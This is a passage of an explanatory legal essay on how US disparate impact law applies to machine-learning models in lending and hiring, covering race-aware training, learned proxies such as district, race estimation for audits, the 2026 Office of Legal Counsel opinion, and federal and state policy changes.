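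| What the lender does | What race affects | Legal position |
|---|---|---|
| Audits a finished model | Only the measurement | Safest |
| Trains models without race, then picks one with less disparity | Which model it uses | Defensible before deployment, but disputed |
| Uses race in training but not in decisions | The model's weights | Less certain |
| Sets a separate cut-off for each race | Each applicant's result | Almost certainly unlawful |

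An audit changes nobody's result, so no applicant can complain of worse treatment. In Ricci, the Supreme Court even said New Haven's pass rates compelled the city to "take a hard look" at the tests.

Models trained without race produce the same result for two people whose files differ only in race. If several such models are equally accurate, a lender needs another basis for choosing one, and a random seed is no better a basis than a smaller racial disparity. But a lender that chooses the model with the smaller disparity is acting on a fact about race.

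Harned and Wallach recommend the third approach, which gives the system data on race during training but not when it makes decisions. They call this a "Goldilocks" solution that reduces bias while complying with Title VII, and compare it to auditing procedures that courts already accept. The comparison is imperfect because an auditor reports a disparity and people decide how to respond, whereas this kind of training uses data on race directly to set the model's weights.

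With separate cut-offs, an applicant's race determines the score she needs. Title VII expressly forbids this for employment tests, and a lender that did it would be treating applicants differently because of race.

### What it costs to hide the trait

Lipton, Chouldechova and McAuley criticised the third approach early on in *Does mitigating ML's impact disparity require treatment disparity?* (2017). They call such methods disparate learning processes and illustrate the problem with the example of an employer whose past hiring depended only on experience. In the employer's records, men have more experience on average, and women have longer hair.

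In a smaller version of the example, eight people apply for four jobs, and only experience matters to the work. The first rule hires anyone with at least 11 years of experience. The second adds seven years to the experience of applicants with long hair and hires anyone whose total reaches 14. The third openly sets a cut-off of 8 years for women and 13 for men.

| Applicant | Years | Hair | Experience only | Hair bonus | Separate cut-offs |
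|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Woman 1 | 12 | Short | Hired | | Hired |
| Woman 2 | 8 | Long | | Hired | Hired |
| Woman 3 | 7 | Long | | Hired | |
| Woman 4 | 4 | Long | | | |
| Man 1 | 15 | Short | Hired | Hired | Hired |
| Man 2 | 13 | Short | Hired | | Hired |
| Man 3 | 11 | Short | Hired | | |
| Man 4 | 9 | Long | | Hired | |
| Total experience hired | | | 51 years | 39 years | 48 years |

The hair bonus and the separate cut-offs both select two women and two men. But the hair bonus rejects the most experienced woman, because her data resemble a man's, and hires the least experienced man. With four jobs to fill, no smaller bonus in whole years would select equal numbers of women and men. The separate cut-offs give up only three years of experience and preserve the order of experience within each sex.

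Lipton and colleagues prove that this holds generally. If right and wrong decisions count equally, selecting someone whose chance of success is *p* adds *p* − 0.5 to the expected result. If the company selects a fixed number of people from each group, the total is highest when it takes those with the highest *p* in each group, as separate cut-offs do. A model without access to the trait can match this total only by making the same selections. When the other features reveal the trait completely, a flexible enough model can reconstruct it and in effect apply separate cut-offs. When they reveal it only partly, the model gives an advantage to people who resemble the disadvantaged group.

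They also tested one such method on about 9,000 applications to a master's programme in computer science. Men and women had been admitted at nearly equal rates, so the researchers added bias by relabelling a quarter of the admitted women as rejected. The other features predicted sex only weakly, with an AUC of 0.59. The method changed 43 students from admitted to rejected, including five women. It could raise the ratio of women's to men's selection rates from 0.71 to at most 0.78. Separate cut-offs for men and women brought the ratio to about 1 and reduced accuracy by less than one further percentage point.

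The bias in that experiment was artificial, and the proof assumes that the company knows each person's true chance of success. The loss of accuracy may also be small in practice. In the mortgage experiments by Hays and colleagues, constraining disparity during training barely changed average accuracy. That result does not resolve the complaint about how a model ranks people within groups, since a model can keep its accuracy while favouring the wrong women.

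*Algorithmic Fairness from a Non-ideal Perspective* (2020), which Lipton co-wrote, adds an objection about incentives. An admissions model of this kind could favour applicants in fields that have attracted more women, such as human-computer interaction, over applicants in machine learning. This would disadvantage women who entered the male-dominated field and could reinforce the pattern the model was supposed to correct.

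A lender could avoid the crudest cases by allowing only features that have their own connection to repayment. It could also use race in training to remove a proxy rather than to create one, as the hair bonus does. In the omitted-variable example, including race in the regression reduces the district's weight from −0.12 to 0. If the lender then gave every applicant the same value for race, the model would predict an 82 per cent repayment rate for everyone. Xiang similarly argues that causal methods could help courts distinguish uses of race that cancel its influence from uses that increase it. Giving everyone the same value for race would still leave any disparity that comes from heavy debts, so it might not satisfy a lender that wants a particular selection rate.

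### The case for race-aware design

Pauline Kim argued in 2017 that Ricci concerned action against identifiable people who had already taken a test, and that employers remain free to revise an algorithm for future applicants. Deborah Hellman has argued that using race within an algorithm to decide how to use other traits is not necessarily disparate treatment. Jason Bent's *Is Algorithmic Affirmative Action Legal* goes further, concluding that the law leaves some room for deliberate race-conscious design. That conclusion is less secure since the Supreme Court ruled against race-conscious university admissions in Students for Fair Admissions v. Harvard (2023).

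The third step of a Title VII claim supports Kim's view. If comparing groups made any resulting choice unlawful, an employer could never voluntarily adopt a less discriminatory alternative.

A careful search may also produce the evidence that New Haven lacked. If an employer finds a large disparity and an equally accurate model with a much smaller disparity, it has good grounds to expect liability if it refuses to switch. It could then defend the switch under Ricci even if a court called it race-based. This argument is weaker for a car lender, which can no longer claim that it feared liability under Regulation B now that the rule has no effects test. The mortgage lender can still cite the Fair Housing Act.

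The opposing argument is that if masking, such as adding district to a model in order to turn away Black borrowers, is disparate treatment, then a developer who drops district in order to approve more of them also seems to be acting because of race. The best answer is that dropping a pure proxy makes the decisions depend less on race, whatever the developer's goal. That answer doesn't cover a lender that tries hundreds of models and picks the one closest to equal approval rates. That lender has to rely on the distinction between designing a rule and discarding its results.

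### Coalition for TJ

Courts have tested that distinction in school admissions cases. Thomas Jefferson High School for Science and Technology, known as TJ, is a highly selective public school in northern Virginia. In 2020 its school board dropped the standardised tests and reserved places for each public middle school equal to 1.5 per cent of that school's eighth-grade pupils. Evaluators saw an applicant's number but not their name, race or sex. Asian Americans had received 65 to 75 per cent of offers in the previous five years, and in 2021 they received 54.36 per cent. A parents' group sued, and a district judge found that the board had intended to change the school's racial balance to the disadvantage of Asian Americans.

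The Fourth Circuit, a federal appeals court, reversed that decision by two votes to one in *Coalition for TJ v. Fairfax County School Board* (2023). It found no disparate impact because Asian Americans were 48.59 per cent of applicants and gained admission at a higher rate than any other group. The majority thought that comparing the group's results with its earlier ones would turn the old figures into "an immutable quota". It also found no discriminatory intent. Relying on *Feeney*, it held that wanting to admit more Black and Hispanic pupils through race-neutral methods is different from wanting to admit fewer Asian Americans, even if the policy will foreseeably do both.

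The Supreme Court declined to hear the case, which does not mean that it agreed with the appeals court. Alito (2024), joined by Justice Clarence Thomas, dissented from that decision in *Coalition for TJ v. Fairfax County School Board*. He read the appeals court's ruling to mean that "intentional racial discrimination is constitutional so long as it is not too severe". In his example, a school that is 15 per cent Black has ten Black players on its basketball team of twelve. The principal asks for more white players, and the coach uses a neutral pretext to drop five of the Black ones. Black pupils still hold 42 per cent of the places, well above their share of the school, so by the appeals court's measure they have suffered no disparate impact.

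The example is a strong objection to that measure but a weaker one to the finding on intent, because the principal openly wanted fewer Black players, whereas the Fourth Circuit found no comparable statement about Asian Americans. *Justice Alito Embraces a Retrogression Standard* (2024), a blog post on the dissent, argues that Alito replaced the ordinary comparison between groups with a retrogression standard, which tests whether a group is worse off than before.

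The choice of baseline would matter a great deal to the lender, whose new model lowers the white approval rate from 60 to 58 per cent and raises the Black rate from 45 to 50 per cent. White applicants suffer no disparate impact by the Fourth Circuit's measure, because their approval rate is still higher, but by Alito's the change falls more heavily on them. Any model that narrowed this gap would also fall more heavily on white applicants if the numbers of applicants and loans stayed the same.

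Feeney should protect the lender, because accepting a foreseeable loss to white applicants shouldn't count as intent if accepting one to Black applicants doesn't. But the cases differ somewhat, since Massachusetts wanted to help veterans, while a lender looking for a smaller racial disparity has a goal it can only describe in terms of race.

TJ is also an imperfect precedent for model selection. The superintendent gave the board racial projections for an earlier lottery plan, which it rejected, but none for the plan it used as the basis for its policy. A search for a less discriminatory algorithm consists of making such projections. *The Supreme Court Denies Certiorari in Coalition for TJ v. Fairfax County*, by the lawyers Bhabha, Hartz and colleagues (2024), nevertheless describes the school's policies as having "the intent and effect of capturing diversity", which suggests that a racial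 goal does not necessarily make a policy unlawful.

The law remains unsettled. Bloomberg Law's *US Law Week Feb. 2026 Circuit Split Review* (2026) reports that appeals courts disagree about whether a pupil must show harm to their racial group as a whole or only to themselves before a court applies the strictest constitutional test. *Can Public Schools Try to Boost Diversity?* (Walsh, 2026) reported that new challenges to race-neutral admissions policies were continuing in October. The Office of Legal Counsel has sided with Alito, citing both his dissent and Ricci. The admissions cases are about public schools, and no American court appears to have decided whether a company commits disparate treatment by choosing a model for its smaller disparity.

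### Estimating race for an audit

Many lenders do not know their applicants' race. Federal law requires most mortgage lenders to ask for it, but Regulation B has long barred other creditors from asking in most cases. Xiang reports that people working on algorithmic fairness rarely have demographic data unless the law requires companies to collect it, and that fear of liability has discouraged companies from even measuring bias.

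Bayesian Improved Surname Geocoding is the usual method for estimating race from surnames and addresses. Suppose that, according to census data, 40 per cent of the Black and white people with an applicant's surname are Black, and that Black Americans are three times as likely as white Americans to live in her neighbourhood. The odds that she is Black rather than white change from 40:60 to 120:60, which gives a probability of 67 per cent. The calculation assumes that surname and neighbourhood are unrelated among people of the same race.

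The errors can be large, and they depend on how the lender uses the probabilities. In the district example of 200 borrowers, 70 per cent of people inside the districts are Black, as are 10 per cent of those outside. A model that approves only people outside the districts has a true disparity of 62.5 points. If an auditor who has only addresses labels everyone inside as Black and everyone outside as white, the measured disparity is 100 points. If the auditor instead counts each person inside as 70 per cent Black and each person outside as 10 per cent Black, the measured disparity is 62.5 points, the same as the true one.

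Weighting works here only because the model treats everyone in the same area alike. Suppose instead that a lender approves every white applicant and half of the Black applicants in both areas. The true disparity is 50 points, but the weighted estimate is only about 19, because weighting by address misses differences in how the lender treats neighbours. Adding surnames helps somewhat, but the audit will still detect geographic proxies more easily than other kinds. A lender that searches with such estimates may favour models that rely less on location and overlook others that would reduce the true disparity more.

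Using estimated race in decisions is no safer than using recorded race. A lender that set separate cut-offs by estimated race would be in much the same position as a pension fund that guessed its members' sex from their purchases and charged more to those it guessed were women. The lender would also apply the wrong cut-off to everyone whose race it guessed incorrectly.

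## Whether effects alone can still create liability in the United States

Duke Power lost in Griggs although the lower courts had found no intent to discriminate. Lawyers explain that result in two ways, and whether a disparity learned by a model creates liability depends largely on which explanation a court accepts.

On one view, disparate impact law exists to catch hidden intent to discriminate. An employer who wants to keep Black workers out won't announce it, but he may adopt a needless test that most Black applicants fail. Justice Scalia suggested in his Ricci concurrence that the doctrine might survive as "an evidentiary tool" for exposing such employers.

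On the other view, the law removes barriers that keep capable people out for no good reason, whatever the employer intended. In Griggs, Burger called these "artificial, arbitrary, and unnecessary barriers". A man who can run the machinery but has no diploma is denied the same job whether his manager requires diplomas out of dislike for Black workers or without having thought about it.

The two views arguably lead to the same result in the Duke Power case, because the company had a history of segregation and introduced its tests on the day Title VII took effect. They lead to different results for learned proxies, because a model can produce a large disparity that nobody wanted.

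### A disparity as evidence of intent

Suppose 1,000 employers use written tests, and 50 of them secretly want to exclude Black applicants and choose tests that do so. Another 95 use tests that produce an equally large disparity by accident. About a third of the 145 employers with a large disparity therefore acted from a bad motive, compared with one in 20 of all the employers. That difference gives a court good reason to look harder at employers whose tests produce a large disparity.

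Now suppose 1,000 employers train models on ordinary records. The same 50 have bad motives and large disparities, but 760 of the honest employers also end up with large disparities because information about race is spread throughout the data. Only 50 of the 810 employers with large disparities, about 6 per cent, have bad motives, so the court learns almost nothing about motive from a disparity.

The figures are invented, but the pattern should hold generally. The more often models infer race without being told to, the less we can infer from a disparity about the intent of the people who use them. The law should mostly leave those 760 employers alone if its only purpose is to expose intent, but they are the main reason to have it if its purpose is to remove unjustified barriers.

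### The Office of Legal Counsel's argument

The Justice Department's Office of Legal Counsel advises the rest of the executive branch on the law. In February 2026 Andrea Lucas, who chairs the EEOC, asked it whether Title VII's disparate impact provisions were constitutional as her agency interpreted them. On 9 June T. Elliot Gaiser, who heads the office, answered that they were not. The office adopted the first view of the doctrine, under which a practice is unlawful only if it reflects a significant likelihood of intentional discrimination.

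Gaiser's argument starts from the constitutional guarantee of equal protection. In Students for Fair Admissions v. Harvard (SFFA, 2023), the Supreme Court ruled against race-conscious university admissions and left governments very little room to sort people by race. Gaiser adds that a government may not pressure others into doing what it may not do itself. Nearly every hiring practice affects some group more than another, so an employer who is liable for effects alone has a strong reason to adjust its decisions to even out results across racial groups. Gaiser concludes that the law would then be compelling race discrimination.

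Gaiser finds the remedy in Louisiana v. Callais (2026), a case about section 2 of the Voting Rights Act, which Congress had amended to cover discriminatory results. Courts had applied the section broadly for decades, but the Supreme Court held that it imposes liability only when the circumstances support a strong inference of intentional discrimination. Gaiser would read Title VII the same way, because courts prefer a reading that keeps a statute constitutional if its words allow one. The Volokh Conspiracy (2026), a legal blog, describes Gaiser's opinion as a call for the Supreme Court to "update" Griggs just as it updated the leading voting precedent in Callais.

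The comparison with voting is weaker because a state that has to create a majority-Black district must consider where Black voters live, while an employer with a useless diploma requirement can comply with Title VII by dropping it, without considering anyone's race. If the requirement is useful, the employer can keep it and defend it. Gaiser's worry about incentives is stronger for an employer that compares hundreds of models and picks the one with the smallest racial disparity, because that employer acts on racial outcomes.

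Griggs is a difficult case for Gaiser because the Supreme Court accepted that Duke Power had no discriminatory intent. He answers that the company's history and the date of its new tests pointed to at least a serious risk of such intent. He also relies on Burger's reference to Aesop's fable, in which the stork and the fox are offered milk in a vessel that only one of them can use. He argues that whoever offered the milk knew the other animal would go without and wanted that result. But Burger used the fable to explain that the vessel must be one that every job-seeker can use, which fits the barrier theory better.

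### Three corrections

Gaiser would change each step of a disparate impact claim.

| Step | Before the opinion | Under the opinion |
|---|---|---|
| Causation | The plaintiff identifies a practice and shows that it causes a disparity | The plaintiff must also rule out external factors and the employer's other practices, with supporting facts from the start of the case |
| Business necessity | The employer proves that the practice is job related and consistent with business necessity | The practice need only be rational, convenient or helpful, and many common requirements are presumed to be job related |
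| Alternative | Courts disagree about whether it must be equally effective or only comparable | It must be equally effective, taking cost and other burdens into account |

The opinion covers employment, so suppose an employer has 200 records with the same figures as the mortgage lender's, except that the outcome is staying in the job for a year instead of repaying a loan. District is again a pure proxy. If the employer had hired only people from outside the districts, the share of hires who left within a year would have fallen from 18 to 12 per cent.

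### Business necessity for a pure proxy

Cutting early departures by a third is plainly helpful, so the employer would probably win on business necessity. It might not need those figures, because Gaiser presumes that background checks, aptitude tests, school-leaving requirements and university entrance scores are related to the job, and would reject only practices with no plausible connection to it. He objects to the Uniform Guidelines partly because they list 34 essential items for documenting a single criterion validity study. Under his approach, a company that had never tested its model properly would be at little disadvantage.

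The plaintiff can still draw an argument from one of Gaiser's own footnotes. He writes that racial diversity can't count as a business necessity because it is not race-neutral, and that basing decisions on customers' racial preferences is intentional discrimination. By the same reasoning, an employer should not be able to defend a feature that helps only because it reveals race. The employer would reply that it wants workers who stay, which is a race-neutral goal. That reply resembles Los Angeles's defence in Manhart, where the department wanted to predict lifespans and used sex to do it. The footnote therefore supports a good argument against a pure proxy but only a weak one against a mixed proxy.

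### Causation for a pure proxy

An expert can show the effect of the district variable by running the model without it, which is clearer evidence than most plaintiffs had when they challenged paper tests. Without district, the model predicts an 82 per cent chance of staying for everyone. With a cut-off of 80 per cent, the employer would hire everyone, and the disparity of 62.5 percentage points would disappear.

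The employer could still blame outside causes, since it did not segregate the city or create whatever makes its Black workers leave sooner. Gaiser seems to accept this kind of defence. He criticises EEOC guidelines on affirmative action for encouraging employers to consider the effects of discrimination by other people and institutions, which he thinks conflicts with a strict causation requirement. If courts applied that criticism to disparate impact claims, employers would escape liability for most learned proxies, because models learn from differences that already exist. The Court would probably have decided Griggs the other way too, since Burger traced the gap in test results to North Carolina's segregated schools.

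Requiring plaintiffs to allege facts about causation at the start would hurt their cases more in practice, because an expert needs the model and the applicants' records to show causation, and plaintiffs rarely have these when they sue. Judge Lin let the Workday case proceed on much less.

### Alternatives to a pure proxy

The employer's simplest alternative is to drop district. That would remove the disparity but raise early departures from 12 back to 18 per cent, so it would not be equally effective. The employer might do better by finding out why people leave and measuring that directly, but that would cost money. Gaiser counts cost against an alternative, and he would let the employer win whenever the cost or effectiveness is reasonably debatable.

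That last rule matters a great deal for models because small differences in performance are nearly always debatable. Upstart's monitor resolved that doubt in favor of the alternatives. Gaiser would resolve it in favor of the company, so a plaintiff might have to show that the alternative was reliably as good, which may be impossible with a few hundred applicants.

Gaiser adds "an equally effective" in square brackets before "alternative employment practice" when he states the statutory test. Those words are not in the statute. He takes the standard from Wards Cove, which the 1991 Act excluded from this step.

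His reason for the requirement follows from his theory. If an employer refuses an alternative that has no drawbacks, it becomes more plausible that the employer wants to keep the disparity. If the alternative costs more, the cost explains the refusal. But when a company uses a model, the explanation is often that nobody looked for an alternative. That doesn't show a bad motive, even though applicants have lost jobs without good reason.

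The opinion also leaves an employer that does look for disparities in a difficult position. Gaiser treats refusing an equally good model with a smaller disparity as evidence of intent, but he also writes that race-neutral actions are intentional discrimination if their purpose is to alter the racial balance. An employer that switches models to reduce a racial disparity seems to fit that description. It could say that it was complying with Title VII, but Gaiser does not explain when that would be enough.

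### The replies

Pauline Kim and Olatunde Johnson of Columbia Law School answered the opinion in an essay, "Affirming the Constitutionality of Title VII Disparate Impact Doctrine". In the abstract, which appears in Legal Theory Blog's *Kim & Johnson on the Constitutionality of Disparate Impact* (2026), they accuse the Office of Legal Counsel of inventing a conflict between the doctrine and equal protection. They argue that Title VII does not require racial proportionality, since an employer can keep a practice that causes a disparity if it can justify the practice. They also object that the opinion offers no evidence that the doctrine forces employers to discriminate.

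They have a good point about the evidence. Gaiser's main example is New Haven's decision to discard its firefighters' test results, and the city lost the resulting lawsuit. He replies in a footnote that the city's mistake shows how strongly the law pushes employers towards race-conscious decisions even when they face no real liability. He may be right, but one city's mistake can't show how often this happens, or that employers would respond the same way to a clearer rule about what they have to justify.

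Kim and Johnson's argument from the statute's text is also strong. When Congress wrote disparate impact into Title VII in 1991, it did not mention intent in the three steps, and it reserved damages for intentional discrimination. If winning a disparate impact claim meant proving that intent was likely, it would be odd to deny the winners those damages.

After Callais, clear statutory text offers less protection than before. Congress had amended the Voting Rights Act specifically to cover results, but the Supreme Court still tied liability to an inference of intent. The National Women's Law Center's *The Office of Legal Counsel's Opinion* argues that Callais has no bearing on jobs because it concerned voting and the Fifteenth Amendment. That difference is real, but the Justices who decided Callais may not find it decisive. Gaiser's promise to resolve the tension between disparate impact claims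 and a "colorblind Constitution" also quotes a voting case, from June 2026, with the references to disparate impact and Title VII inserted in brackets.

The Center also defends the barrier theory, and includes AI résumé reviews among the practices that can block qualified workers. It notes that removing a needless credit check helps everyone with bad credit, whatever their race. Similarly, if the employer stopped using district, 100 more people would get jobs, and 30 of them would be white. Like white workers in other districts, those 30 had a 90 per cent chance of staying, but the model gave them lower scores because of who their neighbours were.

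Husch Blackwell's *EEOC Rescinds 40-Year-Old Guidance* reports a narrower legal objection from former EEOC officials. They criticise Gaiser for relying on Scalia's separate opinion in Ricci, which no other Justice joined, and for ignoring how the majority reconciled the two standards. The majority opinion supports them only in part, because it settled when fear of liability can justify race-based action under Title VII but expressly left the constitutional question open.

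### Who has to follow the opinion

The opinion guides federal agencies but, as the law firm Sullivan & Cromwell advises employers, it does not amend Title VII or bind courts. A rejected applicant can still bring a disparate impact claim, and a judge must apply Griggs and the 1991 Act until the Supreme Court or Congress changes them.

The National Women's Law Center cites Rise Economy v. Vought, a recent case in which a federal court in California rejected the office's reading of the law that funds the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau. Since Loper Bright v. Raimondo (2024), courts also no longer defer to an agency's reading of an unclear statute simply because it is reasonable.

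Gaiser's opinion does not cover age discrimination, so it does not apply to the age claims against Workday. The Constitution treats age classifications much more leniently than racial ones, so he does not think liability for age disparities raises the same problem.

### What federal agencies have changed

Most of the practical change since 2025 has come from agencies withdrawing their own rules and guidance. According to NCLC, Executive Order 14281 of 23 April 2025 directed them to remove disparate impact from guidance, regulation and enforcement. The Justice Department says the June opinion helps carry out that order. The order could not repeal Title VII or the Fair Housing Act.

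| Date | Agency | Change |
|---|---|---|
| 10 December 2025 | Justice Department | Published a rule removing effects liability from its Title VI regulations |
| June 2026 | EEOC | Gave disparate treatment priority over disparate impact in enforcement |
| 6 July 2026 | EEOC | Withdrew its 1979 guidelines on affirmative action |
| 21 July 2026 | Consumer Financial Protection Bureau | Removed the effects test from Regulation B |
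| 23 July 2026 | EEOC | Proposed to end employers' workforce reports |
| 31 July 2026 | Office of Personnel Management | Removed the Uniform Guidelines from its own hiring regulations |
| 28 October 2026 | EEOC | Withdrew its 2012 guidance on arrest and conviction records |

Title VI of the Civil Rights Act bars discrimination by organisations that receive federal money. The Justice Department reasoned that the statute covers only intentional discrimination and gives no agency the power to go further. The Supreme Court had already held in Alexander v. Sandoval (2001) that private individuals cannot sue under regulations against discriminatory effects, so only the government could enforce them. If a police force used one of the department's grants to run a model that sent patrols mainly to Black neighbourhoods, residents would now need evidence of intent to bring a Title VI claim.

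The EEOC's decision about priorities may matter more to job applicants, because many cannot afford to sue alone. Epstein Becker Green's *The Death of Disparate Impact* reports that the agency called disparate treatment inherently more egregious and decided to stop investigations based on disparate impact. Kalpana Kotagal, the EEOC's only Democratic appointee, objected that employers increasingly use AI tools that can contain biases. The earlier example of the 1,000 employers illustrates her concern, because an agency that looks only for intent will miss most of the disparities that models learn.

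### Credit and housing

The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau argued that the Equal Credit Opportunity Act never authorised the effects test. Winthrop & Weinstine's *CFPB Finalizes Rule to Eliminate Disparate Impact from Regulation B* quotes its reasoning that the Act lacks the effects-based language that courts found in other statutes. The Fair Housing Act, for example, forbids people to "otherwise make unavailable" a home because of race. According to the bureau, the Federal Reserve originally based the test only on the legislative history of amendments passed in 1976.

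The bureau's textual argument is serious, and stronger than the parallel argument about Title VII, because Congress wrote disparate impact into that statute. Opponents cite what NCLC calls 50 years of consistent authority. Greenberg Traurig considers it unclear whether courts will agree with the bureau, in *CFPB Final Rule Revises ECOA Framework, Narrows Disparate Impact and Discouragement Standards*. A rejected car buyer can still argue that the statute itself covers effects, but the regulation no longer supports that argument.

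The mortgage applicant is better off because she can sue under the Fair Housing Act. In January 2026 the housing department proposed to remove its own regulations on discriminatory effects and leave the subject to the courts. But the Supreme Court based its Inclusive Communities decision on the Act itself, so withdrawing the regulations cannot end her claim.

### The Uniform Guidelines

The Guidelines were still in effect when Gaiser called them unconstitutional. The National Law Review's *The EEOC's Regulatory Agenda* (2026) reports that the EEOC planned to publish a final rule in November 2026 withdrawing its interpretive parts of the Guidelines, effective January 2027. Law360's *EEOC Poised To Withdraw Disparate Impact Guidance* reports that the agency had sent the withdrawal to the White House for review by October. On that timetable, the Guidelines are still in effect in December 2026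 but will remain so for only a few more weeks.

The withdrawal would not bind the other agencies that adopted the guidelines. The federal personnel office, OPM, has already dropped them from its regulations, but it still requires federal hiring procedures to be job related and based on a sound analysis of the job. A separate proposal covers the duty to keep records of how selection procedures affect each group, which must go through public comment before it can take effect.

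The withdrawal of the Guidelines may hurt employers. A company that had validated its model under them could show a court that it had followed the method federal agencies recommended. The National Law Review points out that the withdrawal removes this protection but leaves the statutory liability in place. Courts may well continue to use the same principles because they come from decades of validation research and Supreme Court cases such as Albemarle. An employer that discards its validation records now could therefore have no defence.

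The EEOC's (2026) proposal to end workforce reports would remove one of the few data sources available to plaintiffs. The agency estimates that these reports take employers 5.2 million hours a year and cost them about $273 million. The reports contain little information about a hiring model, but the Workday plaintiffs had to use them in place of applicant records.

### Texas, New Jersey and California

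States can impose liability for effects under their own laws, and their choices differ. Texas's Responsible Artificial Intelligence Governance Act, passed in 2025 and in effect since 1 January 2026, forbids developing or deploying an AI system with the intent to discriminate unlawfully. Under the act, a disparate impact is not sufficient by itself to demonstrate that intent. Only the state's attorney general can enforce the act.

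The Texas law would cover a manager who added district to a model in order to keep Black applicants out, but not an employer whose model learned to use district on its own. The words "by itself" may still allow the attorney general to bring a case if there is other evidence, such as an audit showing that district was useful only because it revealed race. Texas employers remain subject to Title VII, so the state law does not protect them from a federal disparate impact claim.

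New Jersey went the other way in December 2025, when its Division on Civil Rights adopted detailed rules on disparate impact under the state's Law Against Discrimination. The rules cover employment, housing and lending, and they apply to automated tools. An applicant can challenge a learned proxy without proving that anyone meant to discriminate, and the company then has to justify its use.

California's rules on automated hiring systems, in effect since October 2025, also cover practices with discriminatory effects. They define a proxy as a characteristic closely correlated with a protected trait, which would include both heavy debts and the employer's districts if the correlation were strong enough. Evidence that a company tested for bias, or failed to, is relevant to both a claim and the company's defence, which gives employers a reason to run audits. Employers must also keep the relevant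 records for four years, which should help plaintiffs measure selection rates, something the Workday plaintiffs could not do.

### Colorado

Colorado tried a third design. Its AI act, as passed in 2024, required developers and users of high-risk systems to take reasonable care to protect people from known or foreseeable algorithmic discrimination. The act defined this discrimination to include unlawful differences in impact as well as in treatment. A company would therefore have been at fault for failing to take precautions, much as under Páez's negligence proposal.

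Companies objected that the duties were costly and vague. In a special session in August 2025, legislators failed to agree on a replacement for the act and instead postponed its start from February to 30 June 2026.

The federal government has also pressured the states. Executive Order 14281 directed the attorney general to consider whether federal law overrides state laws that impose liability for effects. In December 2025 President Trump signed another order, which criticised Colorado's act by name and set up a Justice Department task force to challenge state AI laws in court. Neither order can invalidate a state law without action by a court or Congress.

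### Massachusetts and Earnest

States do not need a special AI law to act against learned proxies. In July 2025 the Massachusetts attorney general reached a $2.5 million settlement with Earnest, which lends to students and graduates. She relied on the state's general consumer protection law as well as federal credit law.

According to the attorney general, Earnest's model used the cohort default rate, the share of a college's former students who default on their federal loans. She alleged that this disadvantaged Black and Hispanic applicants and that the company had not tested its models for such disparities. She also objected to a rule that automatically rejected some applicants because of their immigration status.

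The cohort default rate works much like the lender's districts. It lowers the score of an applicant with a good repayment record because other people from her college defaulted. It is probably a mixed proxy, since a college that leaves its students with poor job prospects may make repayment harder for all of them. Earnest could have argued that this justified at least part of the weight, and the attorney general could have asked why the company did not rely more on each applicant's own income and debts. The case settled, so no court decided either point. Earnest agreed to test its models and improve its oversight of them, which gave the state much of what a duty to search would require without having to prove that anyone intended to discriminate.
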